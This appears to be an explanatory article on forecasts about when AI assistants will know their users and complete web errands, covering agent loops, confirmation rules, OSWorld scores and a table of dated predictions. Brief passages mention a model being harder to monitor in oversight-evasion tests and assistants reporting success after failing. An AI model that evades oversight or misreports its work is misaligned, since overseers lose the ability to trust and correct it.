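# When AI assistants will know their users and complete web tasks reliably: forecasts and evidence

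## What an assistant needs in order to act for someone on the web

An AI assistant is software that uses a language model to answer questions and take actions for a particular user. For example, it can file a refund claim from the user's account, rather than just explain how to do so as a chatbot would. To do this, it needs facts about the user and a way to operate the websites where people book, shop and pay.

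Several large companies now offer such assistants. Meta released one called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes software that remembers details a person mentioned only once, opens a browser, fills in forms and books travel. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with assistants called dots. Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that each dot works from its own cloud computer and learns its owner's preferences from feedback. OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

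Companies and independent forecasters have predicted for years that AI assistants will soon know their users' circumstances and complete their web tasks without supervision. Judging those predictions requires a fairly exact idea of what such a task involves, so it helps to break one into its parts.

### One errand

Suppose a user types: "Move my dentist appointment to a day I am free, with my usual dentist, and tell my partner."

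Somebody who lives with the user could do this in five minutes, but a stranger would not know enough to start. The stranger would need to know which clinic the user goes to, which dentist is the usual one if the practice has four and a stand-in did the last check-up, who the partner is, and whether the partner reads texts or email. "Free" is probably the hardest word in the sentence to interpret, because a Thursday can look empty in the calendar when the user collects a child from school at three and has never written that down.

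Facts like these are the user's *personal context*: the commitments, relationships, habits, preferences and past events that a task depends on but the request does not state. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a research survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines personalisation by its effect: the same task can lead to different outcomes for different users. Two people who type the dentist sentence should end up at different clinics on different days. The survey also distinguishes what the assistant has before the task begins, such as records of earlier conversations, from what it learns during the task, such as the user's reply of "not that early" to an offer of 8 a.m. It also distinguishes preferences that users state from those that software infers from their behaviour.

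The survey's vocabulary is mostly about preferences, but the dentist errand also depends on facts, such as the partner's phone number. Using the wrong number sends news of a dental appointment to someone else, whereas slightly misjudging whether the user likes mornings does little damage. An assistant can get such facts from saved memory or connected accounts, or it can ask. Memory may lack some of them. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's Claude assistant, notes that Claude by default does not save topics that some people consider sensitive, including health. It is unclear whether a dentist's name falls under that heading.

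Then there is the work on the websites. A *web task* is a goal that someone reaches by acting on websites or online services, and this one has roughly these steps:

1. Open the clinic's booking page and log in.
2. Find the existing appointment and note the dentist, the length and the type of visit.
3. List the open slots with that dentist.
4. Compare them with the calendar, and with whatever else the assistant has on record about the user's week.
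5. Submit the change.
6. Read the next page to check that the clinic has recorded it.
7. Correct the calendar and write to the partner.

If a site has no way to move an appointment, the assistant has to book the new slot before it cancels the old one. Otherwise, the user can end up with no appointment.

The errand also requires the assistant to judge when to ask the user. It may move the wrong appointment if it never checks, but checking at every step would save the user no time. A *confirmation* is a pause in which the assistant asks the user to approve an action before taking it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from the period of the company's GPT-5.4 model, has unusually specific rules for confirmations. Its main advice is that the assistant should do all the safe work first, then ask immediately before the risky action. The user must take some steps personally, such as the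 last click in changing a password. The assistant should ask every time before certain other actions, including financial transactions, anything that represents the user to a third party, and "medical-care actions". For less risky steps, such as logging in to a site the user asked to visit, explicit permission in the original request is enough.

Under these rules, an assistant with permission to log in can read the slots and compare them with the calendar without asking. It has to ask before it submits the change and before it messages the partner, even though the user explicitly requested that message. If the clinic's form requires a phone number, typing the number already counts as sharing sensitive data. OpenAI lets developers group several well-defined actions into one question, so a good assistant might ask just once: "Thursday at 2.30 with Dr Okafor, and a text to Sam?"

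Anthropic is more cautious about its own screen-control feature. It strongly advises users against processing medical or health information with it, and recommends that they give it no access to healthcare apps. So even a very ordinary errand comes close to the limits set by two leading companies, and those limits differ.

### How the software acts

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. An assistant that books or buys things contains an agent.

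OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) set out a design in January 2025 that is now old but shows the basic loop for acting on the web in its plainest form. The model powered Operator, a research preview that used a web browser on behalf of some paying subscribers in the United States. At each turn, the system added a screenshot to the model's input, and the model wrote out its reasoning about the next step, using the current and earlier screenshots. It then chose an action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing, which a virtual mouse and keyboard carried out. The loop repeated with a new screenshot until the model judged the task complete or needed the user, for example to enter login details or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

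A language model only produces output, and other software has to turn that output into clicks. This software is part of the *harness*, which is everything around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits on steps. In OpenAI's developer guide, the harness sends the task to the model, runs each action the model returns, sends back a picture of the changed screen, and repeats this until the model returns no more actions. OpenAI found in 2025 that its model completed more of the tasks on one test when the harness allowed it more steps. A success rate therefore applies to a model and its harness together, and a forecast that names only the model is incomplete.

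Xu and colleagues put the loop into notation. At step *t* the agent chooses an action aₜ by a rule, or policy, written

π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the outside world as far as the agent can observe it and hₜ is what the agent has accumulated internally. After the action, the internal state updates to hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the cycle repeats until some stopping condition holds. For a personalised agent the policy gains one more term:

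π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ),

where pᵤ stands for the preferences of user *u*. In the dentist errand, sₜ might be the page of open slots, hₜ would include the discovery that the existing booking is a forty-minute check-up, and pᵤ would include the user's dislike of mornings. The extra term is there at every step, not only at the start. If pᵤ is wrong, a flawless series of clicks will book the wrong day.

The loop can end before the errand is finished. The model may stop to ask something, or the harness may cut it off. A sample program in the newer edition of OpenAI's developer guide, for example, stops with an error after 20 responses. The model may also return a final answer, but that is only its own report that the work is complete. OpenAI's samples do not rely on that report. In one, the model fills in a form to create a visitor's badge, and the program then reads the page and raises an error unless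 the finished badge is there. Purchases also need checking. In November 2026 OpenAI gave dots a payment feature called Wallet, and OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, warns that a user's approval does not by itself confirm an order and that users should look for the merchant's confirmation. Similarly, the entry in the clinic's own system determines whether the dentist errand is done.

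Screenshots are the most general kind of observation because they work on any page a person could use, but they are slow. An agent can instead read the page's text and code, which give it a button's label directly. It can also skip the page and use a programming interface, a channel through which two programs exchange data without a screen. Companies offer ready-made connections of this kind under names like "connectors" and "plugins".

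Current assistants mix these routes. By July 2025, OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent, a successor to Operator. According to a company description quoted by VentureBeat, it could open a page in a text or visual browser and process a downloaded file with typed commands. For speed and accuracy, Anthropic now has Claude use a connector if there is one, then the browser, and control of the screen last. Fetching messages through a connection to Slack, the workplace chat service, takes seconds, while clicking through Slack on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Riley. For work done through a screen, OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the interface, since one program can combine many clicks.

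In the dentist errand, the assistant would probably use connectors for the calendar and the message to the partner. The clinic's booking page probably has no connector, unless the clinic uses a large booking service that offers one. The assistant would therefore probably have to book the appointment, the step with the most at stake, by the slower and more error-prone route.

### Four claims that forecasts run together

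A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for grading them. The *success rate* is the share of those tasks that a system completes correctly, with one attempt at each unless the testers state otherwise. Forecasters rely heavily on success rates and often fail to distinguish between four claims: that an assistant can do a task, that it usually does it, that a user can safely leave it to do the task unsupervised, and that many people do so.

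An assistant may be able to do a task without doing it reliably, as a small table of trials that OpenAI published with its 2025 model shows. The model succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts to build a playlist of popular American songs from the 1990s, but in only 3 out of 10 attempts to find a townhouse in Seattle with certain features and within a certain budget. A video of a successful house search would have looked impressive even though the model usually failed.

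In the same table, one task was to find a London concert hall for 150 people at under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. The model succeeded 8 times in 10 when the request gave an end time and told it to look in the site's filters section, but only 3 times in 10 without those hints. Whether it usually completes a task therefore depends on how the user words the request, and people with everyday requests, such as moving a dentist appointment, do not include hints like these. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. Software that succeeds 74% of the time would still score ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

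Whether a user can leave the assistant alone depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice in time. Nine successes in ten may be enough for making playlists but is poor for booking medical appointments, particularly if the assistant reports success when it has failed. In the strict sense, leaving the assistant alone requires *unattended completion*, which means the assistant finishes the task correctly with no human help, correction or approval after the request.

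Benchmarks often remove safeguards that real products include. One of the sample test tasks that OpenAI published in 2025 gave the model full authority to act and added, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Operator, running the same model, asked users to approve orders and emails before it sent them, required them to watch while it worked on email sites, and declined banking transactions. The test could show whether the model would finish the task by itself, but not how much harm a mistake would have done, since the test account contained nobody's real appointments.

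Assistants in late 2026 still ask for approval before some actions. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta. Riley describes an early tester of dots who had forgotten to bill a publication; the dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for approval to send it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example, in which a dot spots a price drop on a television and starts a refund request "once you approve". A five-second approval may be just what the user wants, and the assistant has still done most of the labour, but none of these tasks would meet a forecast's condition of completion "without supervision". Users can require fewer approvals for connected apps, where OpenAI lists permission settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", though the latter is open only to eligible apps and accounts.

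The fourth claim is about how people use assistants. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* reported in September 2026 that agents were popular with programmers but "have yet to catch on widely". This is weak evidence, because it is a passing remark in a news story from before OpenAI released dots. Even good figures on use would not settle the third claim. People may refuse to leave a dependable assistant alone, out of habit or because the websites they need block it. They may also give an undependable one every permission it asks for, because the questions annoy them. If millions of people sent the dentist message and put their phones away, the fourth claim would be true, and it could stay true for quite a while even if one in twenty of them went to the dentist on the wrong day.

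## Dated forecasts since 2016 and how they turned out

In 2016 the World Economic Forum named AI personal assistants one of the year's top ten emerging technologies. The entry, published in Scientific American as *Open AI Ecosystem Portends a Personal Assistant for Everyone* (2016), noted that chief executives and celebrities have people to book their travel and schedule their appointments. It predicted that "soon—maybe even this year" most people could afford similar help for the price of a few lattes a month.

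The Forum's experts thought that Siri, Cortana and the other voice assistants of the time mainly lacked context. A human assistant knows when the boss is tired or busy and which people matter to the boss. The experts expected software to learn such things from a user's messages, calendar, finances and even bathroom scale. As evidence, they cited a Microsoft Research system that could tell when a user was too busy to take a call, and a system from Angel.ai that let users search for flights in plain English.

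They correctly identified what was missing but got the date badly wrong. Seven years later, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates still called software "pretty dumb".

### Two forecasts for 2028

Gates made that remark in November 2023, in a blog post predicting that software would "change completely" within five years. Taylor (2023), in *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, quoted his central claim that "anyone who's online will be able to have a personal assistant" far beyond the technology of the day. This claim is weaker than Taylor's headline because it would be true if such an assistant were sold everywhere at a modest price, whereas the headline would require billions of people to use one. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made the stronger claim two months earlier, also with a five-year deadline.

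Gates gave examples that make his forecast easier to judge. If a friend has just had surgery, the agent "will offer to send flowers" and be able to order them. That wording lets the agent ask for confirmation first, so assistants like those Meta and OpenAI released in autumn 2026 are already fairly close. In another example, the user wants to see an old college roommate and the two people's agents find a time, which requires the roommate to have an agent too. The Decoder's *Bill Gates says AI agents will send a shock wave* quoted a bolder prediction: "You won't have to use different apps for different tasks." Nearly two years remain, and such agents look much more likely to be available in time than to be used by everyone.

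### The Siri that came two years later

Apple made a narrower, shorter-term promise on 10 June 2024, when it introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that would combine generative models with the user's personal context (Apple, 2024). Axios' *AI may have just had its iPhone moment* (2024) reported that a writing assistant, image and emoji generators and a somewhat better Siri would come that autumn. "Over the coming year", Siri would begin to answer questions using what was on the screen and information from several apps.

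Two of Apple's examples were "Open that podcast my wife sent a few days ago" and "What time does my mom's flight land?" For the first, Siri would have to know who the user's wife was, search mail and messages for a recent podcast link from her, and open it in the podcast app. Both requests depend almost entirely on personal context. Neither buys, books or changes anything, and both are much easier and less risky than moving a dentist appointment.

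Apple still missed the date. In March 2025 it said the personal features would take longer than it had thought, and it had not released them by the end of June 2025. On 8 June 2026, almost exactly two years after the first announcement, Apple (2026) introduced "Siri AI", again with "personal context understanding" and awareness of the screen. *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini* (Dotson, 2026) described a rebuilt assistant that could also operate apps, and reported a partnership with Google, whose Gemini models compete with OpenAI's.

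According to Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Siri finds things using the iPhone's own index of the user's texts, emails, calendar entries and other information. The phone handles simple requests by itself. For harder ones, it sends a selection of that information to a larger model in the cloud, which runs on Gemini technology but is different from Google's Gemini assistant.

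Bhutani asked both assistants to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open at the weekend, and arrange lunch. Siri found the message, looked up the opening hours on the web and, after a further request, drafted the email at the first attempt. Gemini got the opening hours right, but it found neither the text message, although it had access to messages, nor a test invitation that Bhutani had sent by email. When asked to plan the day, Siri found overdue tasks in an email from a project-management service and suggested finishing them.

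That is good evidence that Siri could do the sort of thing Apple had promised, but weak evidence of how often it could do it. Bhutani had used a developer's test version for two days, on one person's data, and warned that its performance could be unpredictable. Other early testers were also fairly positive. Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, compared Siri with Apple's 2024 promises and judged that it was "finally catching up". Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after a month of use.

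Apple released the new Siri to the public with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026, about fifteen months after the original deadline. The journalist David Pogue then tried 125 requests, and Christoffel (2026) reported the test under the headline *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. If each "thing" was a separate request, Siri handled at least four in five. This count is useful, but it gives a trivial request the same weight as a search through years of email, and it does not show whether the same request would work again the next day.

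Siri still could not take over a whole job. For lunch, it produced a draft that Bhutani had to send. In November, *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* (Pandey, 2026) reported job listings for an Apple agent that would complete complex tasks for users and rival Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. The hiring suggests that Apple did not consider the Siri it had just shipped to be such an agent.

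### Agents in 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents "may" start to join the workforce that year and make a real difference to what companies produce, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) reported. It was the best-known forecast for 2025, and although it was about employers, people often repeated it as a forecast about agents in general.

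In August, Goldman (2025) reported in *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* from a Berkeley conference on agents that they fell short of the hype, though speakers pointed to "narrow wins" in areas such as coding. Coding did change quickly, and by September Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in money at a rate of more than $500 million a year. The effect on companies' output is less clear. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slower. Anthropic's technical staff, by contrast, gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. Altman's forecast, which he had qualified with "may", came partly true in one profession.

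In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed forecast in a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its passage on mid-2025, "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agents ask the user to confirm purchases. They are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and they "struggle to get widespread usage".

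In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters judged that this passage "seems correct", citing the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, which came with an animation of the software booking a trip on Expedia. They also judged their usage prediction correct but gave no figure. Much of the passage was easy to predict, because Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, was already on the market in April 2025 and already asked users to approve orders. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an online tracker that gave the scenario "100% accuracy", arguing that the predictions counted so far were obvious, very general or already true at publication.

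*AI 2027* predicted that mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a desktop computer, compared with 38% for Operator and about 70% for a person. The best agents were still below 65% in mid-2025 but had passed it by early October. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) said the result came late "by weeks, not months".

That verdict is slightly too favorable. It is based on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, and one of the high scores came from a system that ran each task ten times and picked the best run, which a user who wants to book a single flight cannot do.

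The AI Futures Project estimated that, across all its numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then the forecasters had dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, so the two figures cover different sets of forecasts and the rise is hard to interpret.

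### What surveys and markets expected

OSWorld also appeared in a yearly survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported the results. The best score was 24.5% when the survey began. The median respondent expected 60% by the end of 2025, and the actual result was 72.6%. The median forecast was too low even though half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

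A model can do many OSWorld tasks without using the graphical interface. Some of the more cautious respondents had reasoned that the benchmark requires a model to understand what is on a screen, which language models found difficult. The forecast was wrong about the score, but the score was also a less reliable measure of how well a model can click through websites than it seemed.

Forecasters who could revise their estimates did better. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 72.3% in June 2025, and the last estimate was 71.9%, both very close to the result. But the forecasts came from only a dozen people, who by June had seen half a year of progress that the survey's respondents had not.

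The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* shows how much a forecast's result can depend on grading. The market paid out on the 70% to 80% range, which traders had given an 83% chance. Epoch AI first reported the final score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The first score would have fallen in a range that traders had given only a 7% chance.

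The test also changed. Epoch AI warned that the test's developers kept revising the instructions, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, so forecasts made in December 2024 were for a different version of the test than the one in use a year later.

Forecasts about purchases by AI agents fared worse. The annual State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from such purchases, and that companies would spend $5 billion on advertising through AI agents. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) found no evidence of either and graded the forecast a miss. The closest figure it cited was roughly $1 billion in annual transactions, reported by the founder of a company called Instinct.

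### Forecasts still open

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected agents to be "close" to handling complex tasks autonomously within a year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts three major AI trends for 2026* (2025). That forecast has just come due. In May 2026, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he invited readers to imagine what agents "will be in another year", meaning by May 2027. It is unclear what would count as a failure for either forecast.

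In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, instead made forecasts about specific tasks. Cotra (2026) gave about an 80% chance that by 31 December 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests, including finding a time, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food, a cake and decorations within a budget and to suit the guests' diets. Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests by then, because this requires repeated exchanges with caterers and photographers and keeping a seating plan up to date.

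In August, Cotra scored these forecasts early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Organising the wedding was still far off, and Cotra expected weak reliability and judgement to "really bite hard" on a project of that size. The birthday party was "unclear", because every component seemed to exist but nobody had publicly shown an agent doing the whole task. Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring. Claude Fable's assessment was that an agent had probably done it without anyone documenting it, but Cotra leaned towards the assessment from OpenAI's Sol that this probably hadn't happened. An agent may also be able to do it, but only with more set-up and expense than a child's party is worth.

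That leaves less than four weeks. Even a well-documented party might not show whether the forecast came true, because the forecast does not specify how many approvals a parent may give along the way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from spring 2026, asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. Superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. An 80% success rate is a stricter test than the more usual 50%, but programming differs from personal-assistant tasks such as organising a party.

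The State of AI Report has some open forecasts for 2027 that are directly relevant to personal assistants. One is that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. Another is that Visa or Mastercard will set a rule on who is liable when an agent makes a purchase. A third is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, with no upgrade to its model.

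### The record so far

| Forecast | Deadline | What it promised | Result, or position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum experts, 2016 | "Maybe even this year" | An affordable assistant for most people | Missed by many years |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | September 2028 | Everybody has an AI personal assistant | Open; needs very wide use |
| Gates, November 2023 | November 2028 | Anyone online can have one | Open; products now exist |
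| Apple, June 2024 | About June 2025 | Siri uses the screen and information across apps | Missed; released about 15 months late |
| AI Digest survey, median | End of 2025 | Best OSWorld score of 60% | Too low; 72.6% |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | End of 2025 | Best OSWorld score of 72.3% | Almost exact |
| Altman, January 2025 | End of 2025 | First agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | Partly true in programming |
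| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Agents sold as personal assistants, but little used | Correct, by its authors' own grading |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Mid-2025 | OSWorld score of 65% | Weeks late, on a revised test |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales | Missed |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | December 2026 | Agents "close" to handling complex tasks autonomously | Too vague to grade |
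| Cotra, January 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Child's birthday party, about 80% likely | Open; "unclear" in August |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Wedding for 100 guests, about 20% likely | Open; far off in August |
| Experts surveyed in spring 2026 | 2030 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, even odds | Open |

This sample is small and biased. Journalists report famous people's bold predictions and ignore their dull ones, so the table probably makes forecasts in general look bolder than they are.

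### Where the forecasts went wrong

The vaguest forecasts are hard to learn from because words like "maybe", "may" and "close" make them hard to prove wrong. Almost anything that happened in 2025 would have been compatible with Altman's sentence. Adding a number helps less if the test later changes, as OSWorld did. Cotra's birthday party forecast is much easier to check than either kind, since a parent could try it, but people could still disagree about what "organise" means.

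Several forecasters also treated demonstrations as nearly finished products. The Forum's experts took a research system that screened calls and a flight-search service as signs that a general assistant might be months away. Apple's case is the clearest because we know that 27 months passed between the announcement of a more personal Siri and its release. In TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, the reviewer recalled that Apple had demonstrated the earlier Siri but "never delivered" it, and was therefore very sceptical of the 2026 version. Demonstrations are easier than real use because the company picks the question and knows that the answer is in the inbox, while a real user may have two friends called Sam or a flight number in a photo of a ticket.

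Even when the capability arrives, people may not use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as pessimists expect. Agents reached the OSWorld score only slightly later than *AI 2027* forecast, but ChatGPT agent struggled to attract users and the retailers' sales through agents did not appear. *AI 2027* had predicted the weak uptake.

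Revenue is the main evidence against Patel. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. That revenue shows that customers found the products useful, but it includes chatbots, programming tools and everything else the companies sell, so it is weak evidence of whether people were delegating errands to AI.

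It does show that forecasters can be far too cautious. Respondents could give ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer, but only 58% of their ranges for revenue did. Cotra's 2025 revenue forecast of about $17 billion was also too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year, the longest software task a model could complete half the time would take a skilled human 24 hours. By early March that already looked too low. Progress in mathematics then also far exceeded the forecasts.

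Logistics was only "roughly on track". By August Cotra thought AI was reaching the chosen milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but hesitated to draw strong conclusions from this. Cotra had picked those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. A parent asking AI to help plan a party may not think to mention which two children cannot sit together, whereas a mathematics problem includes everything needed to solve it.

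## Three views on how near dependable assistants are

People who saw the same test scores rise in 2025 and 2026 still disagree about when assistants will be able to complete errands without supervision. OpenAI, and more cautiously Meta, present such assistants as already here or about a year away. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect models to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, also expects a long wait, mainly because consistency is hard to achieve. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the programmer Simon Willison object to the design itself, because they think an assistant with broad access to private data is unsafe however capable its model is.

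### Already here, or a year away

At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, Altman called dots "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined" (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). In the same speech, he promised that users could delegate ambitious work as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). People trust a chief of staff to handle their diary and contacts unsupervised, so Altman came close to saying that assistants can already work unattended.

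Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, but left users to judge. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* lists Brockman among those who declared 2025 the "year of agents", a claim that proved premature.

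The first argument for their view is that models have become more capable. The best score on OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks, roughly tripled during 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the new model as the best available at computer use and browsing, and says it works through ordinary applications "even when those applications don't have an API" (a programming interface). If that holds outside the office, it removes an obstacle to the dentist errand, because the clinic's booking page probably has no connector.

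Harmful mistakes are also becoming rarer, at least on OpenAI's own test. The company gave models difficult business scenarios in which they might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and about 75% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are relative, so they do not show how often Astra still makes such mistakes.

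An assistant that works in the background all day also has to be cheap to run. Alongside dots, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said delivers nearly Astra's performance at a fifth of the cost. Loosemore (2026) wrote in *Here be dragons* that each Muse user costs Meta a lot of money and that the company will not fully scale up Muse until it is ten times as cost-efficient. Loosemore guessed that this might take a year. A fivefold cost reduction like OpenAI's, followed by a halving, would be enough. But OpenAI also lowered the usage limits for new customers on its $200-a-month plan, which suggests that heavy users are still expensive to serve.

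The last premise is that mass use makes assistants better. Loosemore said that over 10 million people in the United States had signed up for Muse and that a quarter of them used it on any given day. Those 2.5 million people deal with more dentists, landlords and airlines than any test includes. When a user corrects Muse or abandons a purchase halfway, Meta can learn where the software fails and send a fix to everybody. This works only for failures that somebody notices. If Muse books the wrong Thursday and the user blames the clinic, Meta will record the booking as a success.

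The premises about capability and cost look strong, but the one about trust is weaker, and the companies partly concede this. On the day Muse came out, Sheasha (2026) promised in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* to give readers a sense of "how — and how much —" they could trust it, a more careful pitch than Altman's. OpenAI turns Astra off by default for enterprise customers and lets them require approval before consequential actions. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI research vice-president, told Axios and other reporters that as models do more by themselves, "we have to be able to trust them more".

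### Better models, slow dependability

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change limits its effects more than capability does. They trace this idea to an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

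Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Assistants might similarly have to wait for clinics to decide whether software may log in as a patient, or for banks to decide who pays when the software buys the wrong thing, and a new model does not speed up those decisions.

Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who find such a bottleneck without asking whether someone can widen it. A clinic could offer a connector, for instance. So on their view, some errands could become dependable quite soon, while a single slow institution delays others.

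It also fits companies better than consumers. A company may have to rewrite its procedures before it can use agents, but a person can install Muse without anyone's permission, and 10 million people seem to have signed up in about six weeks. Consumers can adopt assistants quickly, so the delay is more likely to come from the businesses those assistants have to deal with.

Their other premise is that there is "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They cite their own first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is fairly weak evidence about errands, since moving an appointment is much easier than writing a publishable paper. Still, the dentist errand contains both kinds of task. A program can check whether the clinic's page shows the new booking, but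 it is much harder to check whether Thursday was a sensible day.

Karpathy's argument is about consistency and draws on his experience with cars. He was an early member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be "the decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He used "agents" to mean workers one would use in place of employees or interns. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, pointed out that he and Karpathy were using different definitions. Programs that act in a loop already existed, but software that could replace an intern did not.

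When Patel asked why it would take a decade, Karpathy said that agents lacked intelligence, could not operate computers properly and did not remember what people told them. His ten-year estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail. Part of his list was out of date by autumn 2026, when Muse and dots both operated software and remembered things about their users, although neither learned a job as an employee would.

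The stronger part of Karpathy's argument is what he calls the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth, and in Karpathy's experience each takes about the same amount of work. If a user delegates five errands a week, one goes wrong about every two weeks at 90%, every five months at 99%, and every four years at 99.9%. A demonstration looks the same at all three levels, but the user could probably stop checking only at the last.

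Karpathy recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo self-driving car around 2014. The car seemed very close to a product, but getting there took many more years. He said Tesla gained "maybe three nines or two nines" of reliability in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time today and improves at that pace, it will reach 99.9% between spring 2030 and the end of 2031.

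That calculation depends heavily on whether assistants resemble self-driving cars. Patel objected to Karpathy that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply, so moving to a new kind of task may be more like taking a working car to a new city. He added that an extra copy of a model costs far less than an extra car. Karpathy agreed that software changes far faster than anything physical, but thought language models still made too many mistakes and had too many gaps for the new-city comparison to hold.

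OpenAI reports that unintended outcomes in its test fell by 89% between two of its models, which is almost exactly one nine. If ordinary errands improved as fast, a forecast based on Tesla's pace would be much too pessimistic. But the test measured whether the model avoided harm, and a model can do that by stopping more often, without finishing any more tasks.

Karpathy also warned that a system may look more independent than it is. Driverless cars have remote operators, so companies have partly moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". The person supervising an assistant is usually the user, who approves the invoice and checks the booking. Karpathy also expected trouble from outsiders, and asked what the equivalent would be of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo. A retailer blocking software from its checkout could be one example.

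### Unsafe until the design changes

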